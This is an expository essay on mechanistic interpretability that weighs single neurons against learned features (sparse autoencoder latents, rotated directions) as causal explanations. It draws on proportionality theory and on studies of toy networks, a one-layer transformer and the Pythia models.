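Alexander Gebharter and Markus Eronen argue in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* that philosophers have expected too much of proportionality. They measure proportionality, which they treat as closeness to a one-to-one relation, by dividing the mutual information between cause and effect by the joint entropy of the two. Dividing the same mutual information by the entropy of the effect alone gives what they call the specificity of the cause, the share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes. This sense of "specific" differs from the one-to-one sense that Woodward uses for genes and antibodies.

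The frequencies in the four-neuron layer give the following values for the question whether AB is present.

| Cited cause | Proportionality | Specificity of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| All four neurons, each with its value | 0.25 | 1 |
| The sum A + B | 0.52 | 1 |
| Whether A and B are both on | 1 | 1 |

Gebharter and Eronen compare causes at different levels, asking for example whether a mental state can explain something that the underlying neural state can't. They assume that the lower-level state fixes the higher-level one, so the higher-level variable can influence an effect only through changes at the lower level. Information can be lost on the way but not gained, so the higher-level cause is never more specific than the lower-level one. Proportionality can favour either cause. In one of their examples, the lower-level cause has four equally likely states,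 two of which produce one higher-level state and two the other. If the effect has two values and follows the higher-level state, the higher-level cause is fully proportional and the lower-level cause scores only 0.5. If the effect has four values and follows the lower-level states one by one, the scores are reversed.

They conclude that proportionality can't show that a higher level explains better. On the view they adopt, an explanation is good to the extent that it answers questions about what would have happened otherwise, and the specificity of the cause measures this. By that measure, a higher-level explanation can at best do as well as a lower-level one.

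If the feature is the higher-level variable and the layer's full activity is the lower-level one, their result implies that a feature never supplies more information about an output than the full activity does. That seems correct, but it doesn't support citing a single neuron. Neuron A is only part of the lower level and doesn't determine whether AB is present, so the result doesn't apply to it. Neuron A's specificity is 0.29, while the feature's is 1.

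A lack of specificity therefore accounts for what the neuron leaves out, but not for the distinctions it adds, such as the difference between AC and BC. The full activity of the layer and the feature AB are equally specific, so someone who prefers the feature has to appeal to proportionality in the one-to-one sense or to something practical such as brevity. Gebharter and Eronen also argue that Woodward's later definition of proportionality no longer penalises irrelevant distinctions, which makes it equivalent to specificity. If they are right, the argument against the single neuron still holds, but it doesn't justify a general preference for features over complete activations.

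### Nearly empty causes

Franklin-Hall's main objection to proportionality is that it favours nearly uninformative causes. Interventionists accept anything with at least two values as a variable. If a good explanation must also cover every way in which the effect could have come about, then "red target" explains the pigeon's pecking less well than "red target, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum", and so on for everything else that would make a pigeon peck. No scientist explains anything this way, because it conveys so little about what actually happened. Franklin-Hall adds that it doesn't help to require stable explanations, which hold under many background conditions, because one can write the necessary conditions into each item on the list and make the result as stable as a law of physics.

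The same construction works in a network. Suppose a language model continues a sentence with "est" rather than "is", and someone asks what in a certain layer explains this. One variable always fits perfectly, namely whether the layer is in a state that leads to "est". In the four-neuron layer, this construction gave "A and B both on", which is short and informative. In a large model, the states that lead to "est" may have nothing else in common. Some could represent French prose, and others a Latin motto or the abbreviation for a time zone. Proportionality would favour the full list of states over the feature "French text", so it supports features only if something else limits which variables are eligible.

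*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* answers that proportionality is relative to a chosen space of possibilities. The longer list is the proportional cause if the space includes tickling, and red is the proportional cause if it includes only colours. For a network, one could limit the space to the inputs under study, such as French and English prose, which would exclude the Latin mottoes. This wouldn't remove lists altogether, because even French prose may produce "est" through several unrelated states of the layer.

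Franklin-Hall sketches two possible limits. The first is to require explanations to use natural properties, though she suspects that we would then be copying the list of such properties from whatever science already uses. The second, following John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. This second limit seems to suit neurons, which a researcher can set without first searching for them.

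### Purposes, and what "monosemantic" requires

The eligible variables may also depend on what the explanation is for. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and they compare networks to the systems biologists study. Biologists work at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules. They treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step in one explanation and explain it by ion channels in another. Philosophers call this view explanatory pluralism. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research.

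Under pluralism, neurons are suitable units for some questions but not all. Neuron A is the right unit for someone who plans to delete it and wants to know what will change. But if the question is whether AB is present, the comparison between the neuron and the feature has a definite outcome that does not depend on the researcher's purposes.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines "monosemantic" relative to the chosen grain of explanation. Researchers have variously called a unit monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components. A unit may meet one of these criteria and fail another. The paper argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single causally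 relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen grain. It treats the other criteria either as inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or as descriptions of what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

By this standard, the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to dog heads facing either way could be monosemantic in an explanation of why the network chose "dog", but not in an explanation of which way the dog faces, where a finer unit would do better. Similarly, neuron A is polysemantic when the explanation distinguishes AB from AC, and monosemantic when any of its three features would have had the same effect. The 2026 definition thus drops the requirement that a polysemantic neuron respond to "unrelated" inputs, which was always hard to apply, and instead considers whether the differences between those inputs change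 the effect being explained.

Many tests in current use address only the inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes one for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions. An explainer sees examples of what activates a unit and writes an account e of it. A judge then uses the account to sort unseen examples by low, medium and high activation. The score is the improvement over an uninformed guess,

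lift = E[s(p_e(z), y(z))] − E[s(p_0(z), y(z))],

where z is an unseen example, y(z) is the target taken from the unit's activations, p_e and p_0 are the predictions with and without the account, and s is a scoring rule. The account "AB, AC or AD" would predict neuron A's activity perfectly, so a positive lift is compatible with three separate features. Nor does the test change the unit to see what happens to the output. Under the two conditions of the conference paper, it supplies evidence about monosemanticity but cannot settle it.

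### Swapping a rotated part of a layer

Testing whether a variable that cuts across neurons is causally relevant requires intervening on it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this, called distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method compares a network with a simple algorithm that the network might implement, and tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing some part of a layer.

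Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two hidden units,

h_1 = 0.94 x_1 − 0.34 x_2 and h_2 = 0.34 x_1 + 0.94 x_2,

and answers "yes" if h_1 + h_2 − 1.8 is positive. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both. On the input (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the total is −1.2, which means "no". Setting h_1 to 1.34 raises the total to 0.48 and changes the answer to "yes". By Woodward's minimal test h_1 is therefore a cause of the answer.

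It doesn't follow that h_1 represents the first input. We can test this by copying the value of h_1 from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, into the run on (0, 1). If h_1 represented the first input, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "yes". But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "no". If we first rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1) for the two runs. Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The total is now 0.08 and the answer is "yes", as it should be.

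For a larger layer the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input, and record the layer's activity for each, h_base and h_source.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, so that each coordinate is now a mixture of neurons.
3. In the rotated base activity, replace a chosen set of coordinates with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back with the inverse of R, put it into the base run, and let the network finish.
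5. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give if one replaced the corresponding variable in the same way.

If D is the matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activity is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source].

The procedure copies whole neurons when R is the identity matrix. Distributed alignment search instead adjusts R by gradient descent so that as many swaps as possible give the right output. The share that do is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) computes on swaps not used to train R. A researcher must also decide how many coordinates a variable gets. The same paper tries several numbers and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, learns the number along with the rotation R. The coordinates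 that belong to no variable form a leftover space, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as holding activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues' first full test was an equality task. The input is a list of four items, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. The natural algorithm computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. Suppose the base is (a, a, b, c), for which the answer is "false", and the source is (d, e, f, f). Replacing the base's result for "w = x" with the source's makes both results false, so the answer should become "true".

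They trained a small feed-forward network that solved the task perfectly, and the learned rotation then reached 100 percent accuracy. On this task and a second one, the rotated alignment did at least as well as both the neurons closest to the learned alignment and the best assignment of neurons found by exhaustive search. The perfect score shows that a variable spread across neurons can carry the algorithm's intermediate results, but it does not show how much better the rotation is than neurons, if it is better at all.

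For the second task, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. They again found a part of the layer that behaved with 100 percent accuracy like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But this part contained two smaller ones, which represented the identities of the two words. They could not split the equality variables in this way. A part can therefore score perfectly in the swap test and still fail the second condition for monosemanticity, because splitting it further may give a better explanation.

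In the four-neuron layer, ten of the 36 ordered pairs of base and source should change whether AB reads as present. Copying neuron A gives the right answer for five of them, while copying either the activity along the direction of AB or neurons A and B together gives it for all ten. For a single feature, then, a small set of neurons can work as well as a rotated direction. But AB and AC can't be given separate sets of neurons at the same time, because both use neuron A. Rotation doesn't solve this, because the directions of AB and AC are 60 degrees apart and rotated axes are always at right angles to each other. Distributed alignment search therefore helps with features that lie along diagonals, but it doesn't remedy superposition.

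### Maps that fit any algorithm

Comparing a network with an algorithm doesn't require R to be a rotation. Any reversible map from the layer's activity to new coordinates would allow the same swap, and features that the network represents nonlinearly would need a nonlinear map. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions an unrestricted map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task, which makes the comparison trivial.

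Two of these assumptions suggest why. One is that different inputs produce different activity in the layer, and the other is that for each possible output, some activity in the layer leads to it. The activity then identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute from it whatever the algorithm computes at that stage, such as whether w = x, and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can produce activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map is then doing the computation that researchers meant to attribute to the network.

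Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. On the equality task, nonlinear maps reached more than 80 percent accuracy in untrained networks with random weights. The first layer was easier to align than later ones with rotations, but not with more powerful maps. They then tested maps on the Pythia language models, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights and could also align the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

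The proof does not apply to linear maps, so the 100 percent result for rotations still holds. But that result now depends on the assumption that the network represents its variables linearly, which a swap test alone can't justify. Franklin-Hall raised a similar difficulty for causes in general. If any variable is eligible, some variable will fit perfectly, so a perfect fit is not very informative. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. But they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as the Pythia models were trained further, which suggests that a map's complexity provides information beyond its accuracy.

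If a neuron and a direction score equally well on the swap test, the neuron's score is stronger evidence because it is harder to attribute to the search. Selecting a neuron from a layer of 1,000 means choosing one of 1,000 options, with no fitted map, whereas a single direction in the same layer has 999 adjustable numbers. A neuron's failure is less informative, because the variable may still be present along another direction.

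## A one-layer language model: single neurons against learned features

Researchers know the features of a toy network in advance, but they have to find those of a language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to extract a language model's features from its activity, then checked whether these features explain the model better than its neurons do.

The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, chose a very small model, a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward block has 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Because the model has only one layer, its score for each possible next token (the logit) is a linear function of the 512 activations, apart from a rescaling step. One can therefore calculate from the weights which tokens a neuron, or a direction across neurons, makes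 more likely.

One of the neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. These four share no obvious property that most other text lacks.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training networks with sparser activity, until only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still mixed features. They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always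 splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition, because it gives a lower loss.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

They then left the network as it was and trained a second one, a sparse autoencoder, to redescribe its activity. Let x be the list of 512 activations for one token. The autoencoder computes a longer list f, whose entries are the latents, and uses it to rebuild x:

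f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The matrix W_e and the vector b_e determine when each latent is active. Column i of W_d is the direction d_i, with length 1, that latent i contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

over many activation vectors. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity among the latents, with λ setting the balance. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise evade the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

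The four-neuron layer from earlier shows why this penalty can favour features over neurons. When feature AB is present, the activity is (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder in which each latent matched one neuron would need two latents with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) gives the same perfect reconstruction with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

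Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and mainly studied one with 4,096. Their statistics exclude 168 of its latents that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

Stronger algorithms for this kind of problem exist, but the researchers worried that these might recover features the network can't access, much as an unrestricted map can find any algorithm in any network. A sparse autoencoder has roughly the same structure as a feed-forward block, so it should be about as powerful. The model's output also isn't used to train it, so if changing a latent alters that output in the way its label suggests, the training objective can't be the reason.

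### Arabic script in one latent and in many neurons

The first latent they examine is active on text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Only 0.13 percent of training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. This share rises with the strength of the response, from 25 percent when the latent is barely active to 98 percent when its value is above 5. Most of the latent's total activity therefore comes from Arabic script, although most of its weakest responses are to other text.

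It also misses some Arabic text. Over 40 million tokens, its activity has a correlation of 0.74 with a score for how likely a string is to be in Arabic script. On five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, it was inactive while a second Arabic latent was active. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the latent is typically active only on the second, while a third latent is active on the first.

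Bricken and colleagues looked for a neuron that does the same job as the latent by checking the 20 inputs that most activate each neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 inputs, and it had just one such example, along with 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. They also searched for the neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent's. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic script is a small part, and the tokens it promotes include Russian and Korean. The researchers think combining languages in one neuron is a sensible way to save neurons, since a text is rarely in two languages at once.

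Whether the second neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the question. "Not English" is arguably one property, so citing the neuron may be a reasonable way to explain why the model predicted a foreign word rather than an English one. The neuron is too coarse to explain why the model predicted an Arabic letter rather than a Cyrillic one. The neuron that mixes citations with Korean can't be similarly read as responding to one property.

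The latent's direction also extends over many neurons, with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of the 512. A direction spread evenly over all 512 would have a coefficient of 0.04 on each. The three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative, so when the latent is on, these neurons are less active than they would otherwise be. A search for Arabic script only among the neurons that the script excites would miss these three.

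Two interventions show that the direction affects the output. In the first, the researchers ran the model up to the feed-forward block, subtracted the latent's contribution f_i d_i from the activations, and let the model finish. The model became worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. In one example it became better at predicting a full stop, a character that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the latent had been more active. In the second, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model then produced text that matched the latent's label instead of continuing to count.

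Both objections to neurons hold for Arabic script in this model. The best single neuron also activates on many other languages, and the feature extends well beyond any one neuron. The latent is the more proportional cause for most questions about why the model predicts Arabic, but it is incomplete because at least three other latents respond to Arabic or related scripts.

Bricken and colleagues chose this example, along with latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), because simple rules can identify the relevant text. They say that such cases are not typical. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and looked at all the latents he found. In a comment published with the paper, he reports that 4 percent had directions well explained by a single neuron and another 4 percent by two to ten neurons,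 while the remaining 92 percent were not well explained by any small group of neurons. The second complaint therefore seems to apply to most latents, though a few roughly match a single neuron.

### Scores for neurons and latents

To compare typical units, one of the researchers scored neurons and latents without knowing which were which. He formed a hypothesis about what each unit represented, then gave it up to 14 points based on his confidence in it, its specificity, and how well it fit both the inputs and the tokens the unit promotes. The examples came from the unit's whole range of activity, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to represent one thing if one sees only its strongest responses.

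They also used the language model Claude to score more units. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from 49 examples. In a separate session, it used the explanation to predict the unit's activity on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. These predictions were more accurate for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to predict whether the unit would promote a given token.

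| Measure | Sample | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median human score, out of 14 | 412 ranges of activity from 162 units | 0 | 12 |
| Mean accuracy in judging promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 100 tokens per unit | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest unit in a second model | about 41 million tokens | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A score of 0 means the annotator could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. The sample is small and the annotator was an author of the paper, but a gap of 12 points out of 14 is hard to explain by either. The last row compares the model with another trained on the same data from a different random start. Latents recur across the two models more reliably than neurons do, which suggests they are not artifacts of one training run.

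A control experiment shows a weakness in the test on activity. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Claude's median score for predicting the activity of these latents was higher than for the real model's latents. Many of them were active on only one particular token, which is very easy to describe. But Claude's accuracy fell to chance when it judged which tokens these latents promote. A unit can therefore have a simple explanation even if the network has not learned to use it, and the effects of latents on the output are stronger evidence for them than their activity.

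The latents also leave out part of what the layer does, whereas the 512 neurons together make up all of its activity. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement that the layer makes to its predictions. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5 percent. The researchers advise against taking these figures at face value, because the missing part may consist of very many rare features.

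Comparisons in larger models mostly concern other units. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well single units distinguish labelled concepts, such as the topics of news articles, in Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. For each unit they took the distribution of its activations under each of k concepts and computed

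D = √(JSD / log₂ k),

where JSD is the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. If the concepts are equally common, JSD is the mutual information between the concept and the unit's activity. A unit that scores 0.4 thus supplies 0.4², or 16 percent, of the information needed to identify the concept, and one that scores 0.7 supplies 49 percent. On five datasets, the average in Gemma was between 0.31 and 0.41 for the model's own units, and between 0.45 and 0.71 for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents.

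But those units are coordinates of the model's hidden state. "Hidden state" normally means the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the result is more informative about latents than about feed-forward neurons.

The score also rewards something other than monosemanticity. With the earlier figures for the four-neuron layer, neuron A would score 0.62 although it mixes three features, while a perfect detector for AB would score only 0.50. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this by assigning a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to a single concept. That rule may overrate rarely active latents, since a latent that fires only once scores 1. The score also depends on concept labels from outside the model, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out.

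Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase single concepts while damaging the others as little as possible. When they weakened each unit according to how strongly its current value indicated the concept, latents did better than the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant units to zero, latents did better in only 19 of 40. Zeroing latents was thus about as imprecise as zeroing the model's own coordinates, which would be surprising if each latent carried just one concept.

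### How finely latents divide a feature

The researcher chooses the number of latents, and this choice affects what the latents represent. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64. With 4,096, they found three. One is mainly active on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384, they found many more, a pattern they call feature splitting.

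These distinctions matter for the model's predictions. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, merges two adjacent digits in a base64 string into a single token. A single-digit token is therefore never followed by another digit, and the digit latent gives digits much lower scores than the letter latent does. Neither autoencoder has the right grain for every question about these predictions. The single latent from the small autoencoder is enough to explain why the model predicted more base64 rather than ordinary English, but the finer latent is needed to explain why it predicted a letter rather than a digit.

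A split may not reflect a distinction that the network makes. One autoencoder had more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. Bricken and colleagues think the network does represent these combinations separately, at least partly, because this allows sharper predictions than adding up what tends to follow "the" and what tends to occur in physics. They also mention that the penalty on activity may be responsible. The arithmetic is the same as in the four-neuron layer. If "the" and "physics" have directions at right angles, the penalty is 2 with two latents and 1.41 with one latent for the combination. An autoencoder with latents to spare would therefore reduce its penalty by creating the combination, even if the network kept the two apart. The penalty that recovers AB from neurons A and B could also produce features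 that the network doesn't have.

Because of feature splitting, the list of features changes with the size of the autoencoder. This undermines the idea that the autoencoder provides a fixed list to replace neurons, but it doesn't refute the case against neurons.

### Directions close to a random start

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an autoencoder's success depends on the directions it learns. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with others that had some parts held at or near random values. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Shi and colleagues cite the result as a warning that autoencoders can score highly even when their directions stay close to where they started.

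The constrained autoencoders scored lower than ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72), but slightly higher on editing specific facts without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). They also accounted for less of the variance in activity (79 percent against 85 percent).

A cosine of 0.8 still permits an angle of 37 degrees, so a direction can acquire a component of 0.6 along something it has learned from the data. The part that decides when a latent is active was also free to learn in this version. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary latents are random, but it does show that the usual tests, including one that intervenes on the model, can barely distinguish a learned set of directions from a largely random one. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that the network uses a latent's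 direction.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43 percent of the features on this data, and 99.9 percent when all features were equally common. Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so even a good autoencoder probably misses most of the rare ones.

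### Mixed and duplicated latents

If latents were the right units, each would carry one feature and each feature would have one latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* checked both conditions in more than 600 autoencoders, focusing on the latents that contribute most to total activity. In its sorting test, the judge put all three examples in the right order 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the others, where guessing would give 17 percent. The difference is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder didn't show it. But one would hope for the dominant latents to score higher, because an explanation is most likely to cite them.

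The dominant latents were also more often redundant. The paper counts two latents as redundant if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, and in the median autoencoder the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many such partners per latent as the average. In the small model Pythia-160M, for example, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the test data, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activity at places where neither latent was active raised the score of the token "aim" by about the same amount, 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other.

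An explanation that cites only the latent for "the" has the same fault that Yablo found in "scarlet", because it suggests that the definite article mattered when a possessive would have had much the same effect on that token. The more proportional cause is the direction that the article and the possessive nearly share, but the autoencoder has no single latent for it.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with human concepts using HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings into basic components. In two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, about 1 percent of these components had a single latent that matched them almost completely. Most components needed more than six latents from different layers, and these combinations matched much better than the best single latent.

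Some of that gain comes from the method, because a search over combinations of latents also includes each latent on its own, so it can't do worse on the data it uses. The network may also divide up meanings differently from the experts, so a latent could be a good unit for explaining the network but match no entry in the database. Much also depends on the type of autoencoder. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 13 of 15 concepts were best matched by several latents when the autoencoder used ReLUs. But across both types tested, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single latent in a TopK autoencoder. So a concept may take up several latents because of the autoencoder rather than the network.

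### What latents have to beat

A latent can be a better causal explanation than any neuron and still be too coarse for some questions and too fine for others. In the one-layer model, the latent for Arabic script is fairly clearly the better explanation, because the output changed as expected when the researchers intervened on it. Later results found faults in latents, but they don't show that single neurons are better. They do show that ruling out neurons isn't enough to establish latents as the right unit. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

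The comparison between one latent and one neuron is also somewhat uneven, because computing a latent takes a weighted sum over up to 512 neurons, with weights fitted to 8 billion examples. If it is legitimate to combine several latents when one is not enough, it should be legitimate to combine neurons too. The fair comparison is then between a latent and a small set of neurons chosen for the behaviour in question, but the one-layer experiments did not test such sets. Researchers have since used Llama 3.1 8B to study whether they can match latents in tracing an entire behaviour.

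## The Pythia models: compound words and the French neuron

Researchers can choose a feature in advance and search for a small set of neurons that tracks it, without using an autoencoder. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are open language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models range from 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. Some of their neurons fit the argument against single-neuron explanations very well, while others look like exceptions to it.

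### Probes that read only a few neurons

A sparse probe is a linear probe that may use at most k of a layer's neurons. It reports the feature as present when

c_0 + Σ_{i ∈ S} c_i a_i > 0, with |S| ≤ k,

where S is the chosen set of neurons and the weights c_i come from fitting labelled examples. With k = 1, the probe simply applies a threshold to one neuron. If it is inaccurate at k = 1 and accurate at k = 3, the layer contains the information but no single neuron does.

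Choosing S is the hard part, because a layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which make 1.4 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used shortcuts, such as ranking neurons by how much their average activity differs between tokens with the feature and tokens without it. They scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tokens it picks out that have the feature) and recall (the share of tokens with the feature that it picks out). In the best layer for each feature, averaged over features and models, probes scored 0.83 with the top-ranked neuron and 0.89 with the top eight. Probes using random neurons scored 0.57 with one neuron and 0.76 with eight.

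Precision and recall also help show whether a neuron and a feature have the same grain. A neuron with high recall and low precision responds to more than the feature, and one with high precision and low recall responds to only part of it. For example, a neuron found in the search for passive verbs in the largest model is active on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions. A neuron found in the search for verbs in general is active on most verbs but not on passive ones. Low precision alone can't show whether a neuron represents one broader feature or several unrelated ones.

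### Three neurons for "social security"

Single neurons fail most clearly with compound words. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is hard to guess from the two words separately. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such pairs. For each pair, they collected 2,000 short passages that end in the compound and 8,000 that end in one of its words paired with a different word, then trained probes on the activity at the last token.

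Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and to German words that begin with "Schönhe". The first test left out all other kinds of input, which is the same flaw as in Franklin-Hall's variable with only the values scarlet and cyan.

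Adding up the activations of several neurons works much better. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one early layer that respond to "social security" but respond only weakly when one of the words is missing. Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases mostly differ from neuron to neuron. When they added the three activations, the total was almost always higher for "social security" than for any other combination of tokens they observed. The readout in the four-neuron layer worked the same way, by applying a threshold to a sum.

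For this feature, both complaints about single neurons seem correct. If we cite only one of the neurons to explain why the layer treats "security" as part of a pension scheme rather than as a synonym for safety, we leave out the other two and include that neuron's responses to unrelated phrases. However, the experiment only measures activity without changing it, so it doesn't show that the model uses the sum. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the low end of their scale of evidence for a feature, and require an intervention for the strongest claims.

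### Is it superposition?

Gurnee and colleagues think so, partly because text contains an enormous number of word sequences worth recognising. They point out that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. Single neurons also predicted the compounds better than random mixtures of neurons did, which suggests that the neuron axes matter in the network and that its features are not simply rotated away from them at random.

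The third reason comes from the weights. Suppose a network stores n features, only one of which is ever present, as n evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α. To recover each feature exactly with a ReLU and a bias b, it needs

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n).

For five features, α² is about 1.4 and b is about −0.4. For 100, they are about 507 and −506. Large input weights together with large negative biases are therefore a sign of crowding, and in all seven models this pattern is strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers. But the construction uses one neuron per feature, so it describes crowding in the residual stream, not among neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that something else could have produced the weights.

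Several neurons might also do better than one if a feature is a union of narrower features. "Athlete" would be a union if the model had separate neurons for baseball players, hockey players and so on. Usually only one of these neurons would be active at a time. The three neurons for "social security" all respond to it together, which rules out a union.

A feature might also be a conjunction of simpler properties. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. Each neuron would be monosemantic, but a probe would need all three to detect the feature. The three neurons for "social security" could also stand for three properties that only this phrase combines. This is less likely because the neurons respond to an odd variety of other inputs, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

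The experiment also does not count features. Finding 21 compounds in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, which has 8,192 neurons in each layer, does not show that features outnumber neurons. That claim still depends on the general argument about how much there is to recognise in text.

### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to the kind of text a token appears in, such as French prose, code in a particular programming language, or patent documents. They found many, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the word. The neuron for French is active on nearly every token of French text and on little else. The exceptions are fairly reasonable, such as French names in non-French text.

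They then ablated such neurons, setting them to zero throughout a text, and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. In the smallest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by 8 percent and barely changed it on other kinds of text. In the largest, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 percent.

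If the loss starts at 3, an 8 percent rise adds 0.24, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. A 0.2 percent rise lowers that probability by about 0.6 percent.

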